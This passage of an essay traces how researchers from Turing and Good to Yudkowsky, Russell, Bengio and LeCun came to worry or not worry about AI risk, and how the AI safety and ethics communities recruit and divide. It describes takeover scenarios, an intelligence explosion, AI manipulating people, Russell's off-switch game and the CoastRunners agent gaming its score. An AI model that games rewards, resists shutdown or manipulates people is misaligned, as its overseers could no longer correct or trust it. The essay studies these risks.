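- B: if so, somebody will deliberately tell one to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, somebody will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defenses will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

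Suppose that a worried researcher answers 50, 30, 40 and 60 percent. The risk comes to about 12 percent. A calmer one gives the same answers for B and C but puts A at 20 percent and D at 98, and gets about 0.2 percent. The first figure is 50 times the second. The difference over timing accounts for a factor of only 2.5, and the difference over defenses for a factor of 20. (These numbers are invented, and neither man has published answers like them.)

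LeCun seems much more confident than Bengio about defenses. In Seoul in October 2026, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun said AI development would be safer than building jet aircraft if it had proper standards, and that no all-powerful system could suddenly appear because progress happens gradually across many fields. Bengio most fears a sudden case, in which somebody finds a better algorithm and runs it on the huge amounts of computing power that already exist, but neither of them can point to a precedent.

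They also disagree about whether an AI needs to understand the physical world to be dangerous. LeCun's example of robots that can't do housework is good evidence that AI lacks something people have. But Bengio argues that a system that has mastered language but has no skill at robotics could still manipulate or pay people to act for it. If Bengio is right, robots' inability to do housework is little evidence of how dangerous AI is.

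### Hofstadter and Marcus

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind at about the same time as Hinton, and his earlier view is on record. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that he and a colleague had put nonsense questions to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. A year later, he said in a podcast interview that the newer systems had shaken some of his deepest beliefs and that he feared they would soon eclipse humanity.

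Hofstadter had long argued that minds depend on loops, in which a system's activity feeds back on itself. He was astonished that networks in which signals pass in only one direction could produce anything like thought, and he gave up part of his theory when he saw their output. LeCun counts much the same feature against language models. He thinks a system that passes straight from input to output cannot really plan, and he has discounted the models' output rather than revise that view.

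Much of what Hofstadter feared in 2023 was that minds like Chopin's would turn out to be less special than he had believed, and no safety measure would fix that. In the 1990s, a program that composed convincing imitations of Chopin had already upset him, because he thought such music came from deep human experience.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of neural networks, argued in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and ChatGPT did not change his mind. Yet in March 2023 he signed the pause letter, as Bengio did. He explained that AI need not be superintelligent to be risky, and that a mediocre system used by millions of people could do plenty of damage. Marcus and LeCun had similarly low opinions of language models, but only Marcus wanted a pause, which shows that a researcher's view of the models' abilities does not determine how much they worry or which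 risks they worry about.

### After the proofs of 2026

Bengio and Hinton still hold the concern they formed in 2023. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, partly so that it can check what AI agents propose to do. The project follows directly from his conclusion that nobody knows how to control an agent. Hinton told The Spectator in 2023 that a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. In August 2025 he suggested that developers try to give AI something like a maternal instinct. Fortune (2026) reported that in March he was still complaining that researchers and companies were not giving much thought to where AI is heading.

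This year's mathematical results have been a harder test for the skeptics. In September, OpenAI proved a famous result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

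By LeCun's formula, a model writing 17 million lines in a single unchecked pass would have to get fewer than about one line in 25 million wrong to have even a 50 percent chance of getting them all right. The proof does not refute the formula, because Claude had a checker, but it shows that the formula does little to limit a system that can find and correct its mistakes.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but explained why it had not changed his view. A gifted mathematician had guided the work, and Claude had relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built over years. Few other fields have comparable tools. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which amazed everyone but led to little else. He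 also noted that he had predicted in 2024 that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

Marcus deserves credit for the prediction. His claim that the proof seems to contain no new techniques is less convincing, because Alpöge's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes new ideas in some detail. Alpöge says that he steered the work to the right starting point, which supports Marcus, but also that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

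LeCun's former colleague Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive would be an odd sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*). A week later, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported that he still thought training on text alone could never produce human-level intelligence.

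LeCun had already treated mathematics as a separate case before the Riemann proof, though he had not forecast anything on that scale. He had told Manyika that a system can rate its own programs and proofs by running and checking them. In October, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026) reported him saying that AI could already prove theorems while robots struggled with chores that ten-year-olds manage without training. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published that same month, in which they reported that a small model represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size.

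Other critics accept that AI can find such proofs but doubt that they are worth much. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people understanding, which 17 million lines of code do not. That is a reasonable complaint about mathematics, but a system can be powerful without being understandable. People who fear losing control of AI would be more worried by a success they could not understand.

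Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI since long before ChatGPT, drew the opposite lesson from much the same facts. He agrees with Marcus that the methods work best where a computer can test the answer, and he thinks improving AI is one of those areas, so the methods could soon speed up AI research itself. That would matter more to the danger than progress in biology, business or robotics, where Marcus may well be right that the methods will probably help much less. Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue does not address this possibility, because a chess computer could not help anyone build a better one.

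## Did the earliest warnings about AI need an incident?

In 1951, when no computer could play a full game of chess, Alan Turing expected machines to take control one day. Yudkowsky came to fear superhuman AI about twenty years before ChatGPT. If people could reach this concern by reasoning alone, it doesn't require a formative incident. Incidents may still matter to people who already have the concern and to those they want to persuade.

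### Turing and Good

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) is a radio talk mostly about how to build a machine that learns. The machine would keep a record of its choices and their results, and a schoolmaster would train it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In the last paragraph, Turing supposed that such machines were possible and said they would probably soon outstrip people. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage.

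Hinton's argument in 2023 was similar, but by then he had PaLM and GPT-4 to suggest that such machines were close.

Turing referred to *Erewhon*, a novel by Samuel Butler, instead of explaining why the machines would want control. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper in which Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed humanity as ruler of the earth and called for the destruction of every machine. Butler had been reading Darwin, and the machines around him ran on steam and clockwork.

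It is hard to tell how worried Turing was. He joked that intellectuals need not fear for their jobs because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. In another 1951 lecture, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Russell says in *How Not to Destroy the World with AI* that Turing was right to be concerned but wrong to think doom inevitable. This seems to read too much gloom into one paragraph of Turing's.

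In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in a process Good called an "intelligence explosion".

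Whether there is an explosion depends on how long each redesign takes. Suppose the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is then

2 + 1 + ½ + … = 2 ÷ (1 − ½) = 4 years

however many generations there are. If the problems get harder as fast as the machines get better, and every redesign takes two years, ten generations take twenty years. That would still be fast, but people would have time to react.

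Good's paper was mostly hopeful. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that it opens by saying human survival depends on building a superintelligent machine early. Its most famous sentence says that this machine will be the last invention we need, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to control it, but people tend to leave out that condition.

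Barrat looks for the origin of the idea in Good's life. Computing machines had helped defeat Germany, so Good had some reason to hope they could save people again. Good also said in a 1996 interview that he wrote the paper after studying neural networks, and IBM had asked him in 1960 to evaluate an early one, the Perceptron. But Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds the same idea in a paper Good wrote in 1959, so it cannot have come from his work for IBM.

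Good's optimism did not last. In 1998, in a biographical note for an award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The reason he gave was this competition rather than an incident, although IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov the year before and Good was a keen chess player.

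### Yudkowsky and the unfinished story

Before he began warning about AI, Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to see it built quickly. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, one of several posts about his past mistakes, he writes that from 1996 to 2000 he wanted a superintelligence of any kind, as fast as possible. He assumed that a mind much smarter than ours would know what was right and do it.

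Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000 with a small question, which he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. If life turned out to have no meaning, a superintelligence might find nothing that it ought to do, but some people would presumably still prefer that it not kill them, among them Brian Atkins, who was funding Yudkowsky's work. Yudkowsky thought the problem was minor, but he was a perfectionist, so he began to work out how to write a morality into a machine.

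Over the next year or two, he changed his mind gradually. He would admit a 10 percent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 percent, and each time he adjusted his arguments but kept his plan. He later thought a single large shock would have been better for him, because the small ones gave him time to repair his position.

Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that the decisive change in his thinking came while he was working on a science fiction story. The plot needed a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without evolution or a mind. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and this gave him a third example. He decided that all three steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. The definition doesn't require such a process to be good. When he looked again at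 his 1997 design for an AI, he saw that it would have turned everything within reach into computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that in late 2002 he stopped planning to write code and admitted that he didn't know how to build an AI safely. Until then, he had never believed on a gut level that "Nature was allowed to kill me", and his account of this change sounds much like a moral shock.

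Yudkowsky learned nothing new about the world from the story. Bayes' rule assumes that a person has already seen everything that follows from what they know, but no one has. So people can also learn by working out the consequences of their own beliefs, which doesn't require an incident. Stories can make a danger seem likelier than it is, but this one wasn't about a dangerous AI. It gave him another case to generalize from.

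Yudkowsky's account may be wrong in places. He wrote it about six years later, and he says he is not sure what order the events happened in, "let alone what year". People who were there had already corrected him once.

### Russell's question and Tallinn's reading

Stuart Russell's concern also began with a novel. In *Human Compatible*, he recalls reading David Lodge's *Small World*, in which a young man asks a panel of famous literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and they have no answer. Russell, who had recently moved to Berkeley, thought of a similar question for AI researchers: "What if you succeed?" The textbook he and Peter Norvig published in 1995 ends with a section on this question that reaches no firm conclusion.

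By 2013 he was convinced that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He mentions no event that convinced him. In November of that year he tried out the idea on an audience of mostly retired people at an art gallery in south London. He asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilization had sent word that it would arrive in 30 to 50 years. He said there would be pandemonium, yet people expected superhuman AI on a similar schedule and did very little about it.

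The best-known scene in Russell's story came after that talk. In 2014, according to Quanta Magazine, he was living in Paris and singing tenor in a choir. He was on the metro, learning his part in Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it occurred to him that the purpose of AI should be the overall quality of human experience. He already had the concern, and this idea gave him the beginnings of a remedy. DeepMind's program that taught itself to play Atari games had shocked researchers a few months earlier, but the company published that result in December 2013, after the gallery talk.

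The remedy was a machine that is uncertain about what people want. Russell and his collaborators showed why this could help with a model called the off-switch game. A robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. It estimates that the room is worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to her, and 10 on average. The robot can book the room, do nothing, or let Harriet decide whether to switch it off. If every value in the range is equally likely, she will want the room 60 percent of the time, and in those cases it is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she stops the robot and the result is zero. Letting her decide is therefore worth

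0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

which beats both booking the room (10) and doing nothing (0). The advantage disappears if the robot is certain what she wants. The model also assumes that Harriet knows what is good for her, which people often don't. But it improves on Turing's idea of turning off the power, since it gives the machine a reason to allow it.

Reading Russell had not been enough to make Bengio prioritize AI risk, but Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, attributes his own concern to essays by Yudkowsky that he read in 2009. He went on to fund AI safety research and help found two organizations that study existential risk.

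### Wiener and Weizenbaum

Specific events did prompt two other early critics. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), spent part of the Second World War working out how anti-aircraft guns could predict a plane's path. After Hiroshima, he refused to give a copy of his wartime work to an engineer who wanted it for guided missiles, and said publicly that scientists were responsible for what others did with their results.

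Wiener is better known today for a later warning. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), he predicted within a decade of Turing's talk that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and people would not be able to stop them. In his 1960 article, he made a slightly different point, that a machine might act too fast for anyone to intervene, so we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. One of his examples was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which had learned to beat Samuel.

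The war and Hiroshima explain Wiener's worry about generals and weapons makers fairly well. They explain his worry about control less well, since the Hiroshima bomb did what its makers intended. The checkers program and his own theory of how machines correct their errors seem more relevant to that worry.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA in 1966. Its most famous version imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists proposed using such programs to treat patients. This disturbed him, and in 1976 he published a book arguing that people should never hand over certain decisions to computers, even if computers can make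 them.

Weizenbaum was alarmed at how readily people confided in ELIZA, a program that understood nothing. He did not say it was dangerous in Yudkowsky's sense, and it was nowhere near that.

Weizenbaum and the postwar Wiener worried about what people do with machines, while Turing, Good and Yudkowsky reasoned about what machines might do by themselves. One would expect roughly this split whatever their personalities, because an incident can only involve technology that exists. A person could witness a bombing in 1945 or a user confiding in a program in 1966, but no machine could yet escape anyone's control, so people who worried about that early on had to reach that concern by argument.

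### AlphaGo, a boat and GPT-3

By 2016 real systems were providing examples. In March of that year AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Yudkowsky was more interested in how it won than in the result. He thought Deep Blue's victory in 1997 had mainly shown that a computer could play chess using methods of little use for anything else. AlphaGo relied on fairly general learning techniques, so he concluded that such techniques would go further than he had expected. This changed his view of how hard it would be to match human intelligence, but he already feared what would happen afterwards.

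That December, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to maximize its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives players points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

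Six months before Dario Amodei and Jack Clark wrote up the result, Amodei had co-authored a paper on this kind of failure, with an imaginary cleaning robot as its main example. So the theory came first, and people who already believed it could show the boat to others as a real case.

An example like this does more to recruit doubters than to strengthen the views of people who already believe. To use invented numbers, suppose one researcher is 90 percent sure that a powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal would be dangerous, another gives it 5 percent, and both treat the boat as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The first researcher's estimate has little room to move and rises to 96 percent, while the second's nearly triples to almost 14 percent. In practice the doubter might well choose a lower ratio, since the engineers noticed the problem at once and a boat in a video game can't stop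 anyone from fixing it.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, mostly affected forecasts. Its design was similar to GPT-2's, but it had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many. Given a few examples of a task, it could often do the task without further training. Many people who already worried about AI took this as a sign that reaching human-level AI might mostly require larger models, and they expected it sooner.

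In the summer of GPT-3's release, a group of volunteers calling themselves EleutherAI met online to build a free version of it. Two of them, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, later helped found Conjecture, an AI safety company. Leahy already took the danger of AI seriously, so GPT-3 probably gave him colleagues and a sense of urgency rather than causing his concern.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

The year after AlphaGo's victory, Yudkowsky argued in an essay that people should not wait for an incident before starting work on safety. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out questionnaires while smoke came into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

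Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Everyone tries to appear calm while checking whether the others are worried, so everyone sees calm people. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. But it gets people to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going.

Yudkowsky predicted that no AI system short of human level would work like a fire alarm, because somebody could always say that the latest task had turned out to be easier than it looked. Experts might not see human-level AI coming either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. These are hand-picked cases,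 and Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. He argues that the two situations feel the same to the people in them, so someone who plans to start work later will probably keep putting it off.

Part of this has held up well. He imagined that in the last years before human-level AI, skeptics would still be pointing out that no machine could hold a sensible conversation. Machines can do that now, and LeCun is still unworried.

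Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agrees that embarrassment makes people slow to react to danger, but doubts that they need an alarm. Even real fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks people usually start to act on a danger as evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few of them speak early and put up with looking silly. She wrote this a year after GPT-3, when she could still describe AI as "a finicky and expensive bad writing generator".

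Later events fit her account better than his on this point. ChatGPT and GPT-4 convinced Hinton and Bengio, though not everyone, and their warnings made it less embarrassing for others to worry. Yudkowsky was right that no event would settle the argument, but people could change their minds while it remained unsettled.

Another objection is that people who don't wait for incidents have no experience to check their ideas against. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, commented under Yudkowsky's 2008 post that anyone trying to make AI safe without a concrete design would probably miss important things. Another reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* said that Yudkowsky's position was "never put to the test", and compared him to someone who spends a lifetime thinking about how to write a great novel before writing a word. Nick Tarleton replied that so much preparation sounds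 better if a bad novel could destroy the world.

Yudkowsky's own history supports the objection. In 1997 he had an elaborate argument, which he considered formal, for building a superintelligence. He believed it for years, and no event contradicted it. He then reasoned his way to nearly the opposite conclusion. I think he was right to change his mind, but he reached both views by much the same method, and another commenter reasonably asked how much his past mistakes had lowered his confidence in his current thinking.

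Good's forecast raises a similar problem. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that tracks such predictions, lists the forecast as incorrect. By 1998 he had two years left and no such machine was in sight, yet he had become more afraid. This was consistent with his argument, which is about what happens if anyone builds one, so a missed date can't refute it.

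Nobody can safely test the whole argument, because if it is right, there might be no chance to run a second test, but researchers can test parts of it. The boat showed that a learning system will exploit a badly chosen score, and an experiment could show whether a system trained to reach a goal will interfere with its own off switch. Legg was right that such tests need real systems, but researchers can run them deliberately while the systems are still weak enough to switch off, instead of waiting for an accident.

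## How do communities keep the concern they began with?

Most people who now work on AI risk joined a field that someone else had started. Few have had an experience like Buolamwini's with the mask, or have argued themselves out of their own plans as Yudkowsky did. As a made-up example, if ten people share a founding experience and their field doubles in size every two years, it will have 320 members after a decade, and the founders will make up at most about 3 percent of them. The founders' concern lasts only if the other members pick it up second-hand.

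### How newcomers learn what to worry about

Several founders turned their concern into organizations that could hire people. Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016, and Whittaker's AI Now Institute followed in November 2017. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists both among the field's new research groups. It also describes a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as a landmark for safe and beneficial AI. Two years later, a conference at Asilomar in California led to principles that several thousand AI researchers signed.

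The AI ethics community has two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, which both began in 2018 and together had published 1,775 papers by July 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they took many of their safety papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Students of AI ethics therefore probably learn what counts as good work from conference reviewers, while students of AI safety learn it more from laboratories or online forums.

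Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, asked how the AI safety community sustains itself. They started in 2022 by looking at who was doing the work funded by the FTX Future Fund, the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire. They then analyzed four places where the community recruits people and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Forecasts give newcomers a date to worry about, and prizes pay outsiders to work on questions the community has chosen.

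The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student interested in the ethics of technology. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and decides to make a career of reducing AI risk. She then takes a job building language models and reads safety research from the forums in her spare time. Her concern comes from a reading list and from people who had read it before her, not from an incident she experienced.

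In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed adds two more books to the list, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Ord and MacAskill are philosophers associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and with longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future. A reader who accepts that view will care a great deal about extinction, even if no AI system has ever alarmed them.

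People in the community are quite open about recruiting. *Building the field of AI safety* credits much of the field's growth to deliberate recruitment and training, and reports that BlueDot Impact's small team has helped thousands of people learn about AI safety and look for jobs in it. *Now what?* is more skeptical, and jokes about a "pyramid scheme" in which everyone doubles their impact by recruiting others, which would leave nobody to do the research.

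Ahmed also objects that researchers post work on the forums without peer review and quickly build on one another's results. Limited evidence suggests that outside checking is rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations or the remaining risk. One person coded the papers, and because the sample is small, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent. If the result holds up, newcomers have few ways to find out that an assumption they inherited is wrong.

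Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety is unusual in these respects. Their paper appeared in a journal issue put together by critics of the AI industry. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, said she had asked around for papers about power that had not found a publisher, and that the contributors then reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said earlier reviewers had discouraged some of them from mentioning power at all. That complaint may be fair, but a group that responds by reviewing its own papers also becomes harder to correct.

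### Words and stories

Newcomers also pick up a community's vocabulary and, probably without noticing, some of its priorities. Bristow and colleagues point out that calling discrimination a "near-term" problem can make people who work on it sound short-sighted, although discrimination will be around for a long time. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest is not a safety matter for the person arrested. "Alignment" can be a euphemism when the system has denied somebody a loan.

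AI ethics researchers can retell the story of the mask, which really happened, while AI safety's best-known story is a thought experiment because the field began mostly with arguments. In Bostrom's version, people ask a very capable machine to make paperclips, and it uses up everything it can reach, including them. The story does much of what an incident would do, since it is easy to remember and listeners can grasp the idea in under a minute. But like a film about nuclear war, it provides almost no evidence of how likely the danger is.

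### The letters of 2023

A dispute can also become one of the stories. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, called for a public and verifiable pause. The research it cited included "Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the center of Gebru's departure from Google.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. On March 31 she and her co-authors Gebru, Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with several of the recommendations, including watermarks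 for synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021, but they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed these. In the summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru's institute, DAIR, attributes the harms to the people and companies that deploy automated systems, and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

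The same day, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw systems already in use. In its newsletter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (2023), it presented the letter alongside the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in which scientists in 1945 urged the US government not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. Within days, the institute had linked the letter to earlier scientists who warned about their own inventions, but critics saw it as another case of powerful people talking about imaginary machines while real ones hurt others.

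The two sides were closer on policy than these histories suggest, since both wanted watermarking and more outside control over AI companies. But the argument continued in May, when a new one-sentence statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reports that more than 350 people signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who already suspected that talk of extinction served the companies could now cite their leaders' signatures as evidence.

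Scholars have used the pause letter to support opposite conclusions. Bristow and colleagues open their paper with it as an example of apparent conflict between the camps. Roytburg and Miller cite the broad support for a pause as evidence that the two communities share a basic criticism of unrestrained AI development. A student who started in 2025 could learn either interpretation, depending on which paper they read.

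### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation itself. They started with 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers that matched a keyword but were about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper got a score:

score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

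Roytburg and Miller scored papers from 0 (pure ethics) to 1 (pure safety) and counted anything in between as mixed. Only 9.5 percent of papers were mixed. They combined the scores of each author's papers into a score for the author, then looked at co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers. They found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship links stay within one group.

If two groups of similar size mixed at random, the figure would be about 50 percent. The method itself produces part of the gap between that and 83.1 percent, so the real separation is probably smaller than the figure suggests, although it is hard to say by how much. A joint paper helps determine the label of everyone who wrote it, so co-authors tend to end up with the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this also breaks the connection between joint papers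 and labels, so the test can't correct for it.

They also argue that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, are on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety authors and ethics authors. Most of this fragility has little to do with safety and ethics, because a few very prolific researchers link almost everyone in the network, whatever they work on. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled among authors, the figure is still 52.9 percent.

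The share of pairs that can reach each other at all is a better sign of separation. Within five steps, chains of co-authors connect 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, modestly below the 21.5 percent they connect when the labels are random.

### Four ways of dealing with the other side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field, and again on how far it integrates the concerns of both. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high and the rest as low gives four modes, one for each combination of high and low scores.

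| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What it looks like | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Researchers try to discredit the other field | 32 |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | They leave the other field's positions alone | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | They include both sets of concerns but avoid the conflicts between them | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | They face the disagreements and look for problems to work on together | 59 |

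Confrontation comes mostly from AI ethics, where 1.48 percent of papers are confrontational, compared with 0.34 percent in AI safety. Safety papers are more likely to coexist with the other field or try to bridge the two. Roytburg and Miller describe two standing complaints that may help explain this. Ethics researchers think existential risk draws money and attention away from present harms, while safety researchers think calls for justice are too vague for engineers to implement. Researchers have more reason to attack a field they think is taking their resources than one they only find vague.

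The counts for the rarer modes are approximate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scores at first agreed only moderately with their language model's (0.48 and 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the two researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are a generous measure.

The fields mostly engage with each other over whose values an AI system should follow, probably because it is easier to take a position on another field's values than on its engineering. Roughly a third of the bridging papers and a third of the confronting papers discuss moral reasoning or how to teach a system what people want. None of these 91 papers deals with making systems robust against attack, which 20 percent of disengaged papers cover.

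### Are there really two camps?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025) question whether AI safety has a boundary to defend. They consider a simple definition under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. *Gender Shades* is AI safety research by that definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organizations often talk about their field, which suggests that the boundary depends partly on custom.

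The studies that find two camps started by looking for two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assumed a binary split to keep their data manageable, and left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring social science into safety research. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' links and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' links stay within their group. These figures combine to give exactly the overall within-group share of 83.1 percent if every link joins two people labeled either safety or ethics. So the calculation apparently leaves out the mixed authors, who were about half of all authors, or assigns them to a side.

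Many other people work on the social effects of AI without obviously belonging to either community. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) analyzed more than 100,000 technical AI papers from 2014 to 2024 and counted sentences that expressed an ethical or social concern. Teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers wrote 49.0 percent of these sentences in 2014 and 71.2 percent in 2024. The share from teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, fell from 25.7 to 3.8 percent. The count includes topics such as healthcare and misinformation, so it covers much more than either community's concerns.

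The objection is right about most individual researchers. The two-camp picture describes institutions better, because the two camps do have different conferences, funders and reading lists. Bristow and colleagues worry that repeating the picture could also make it true, if people come to believe they have to pick a side.

### If everyone forgot the incidents

Institutions could probably sustain the disagreement even if nobody remembered how it began. All the papers in Roytburg and Miller's study date from 2020 or later, so many of their authors presumably entered the field after the mask and the COMPAS dispute, yet the two communities are still somewhat separate. A newcomer needs only a supervisor, a grant and a set of open problems to take up a community's concern, and career selection then maintains it, unless people mostly choose a community that suits values they already have.

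The collapse of FTX in November 2022 ended the Future Fund and tested whether the community could survive without it. Ahmed recalls asking her co-authors why their study would matter if the whole community had dissolved a year later. The community grew instead, so it evidently did not depend on that one funder. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and Ahmed says its performance suddenly made skeptics on the community's fringes very concerned. A new incident may therefore have produced growth that the community's institutions could not have produced alone.

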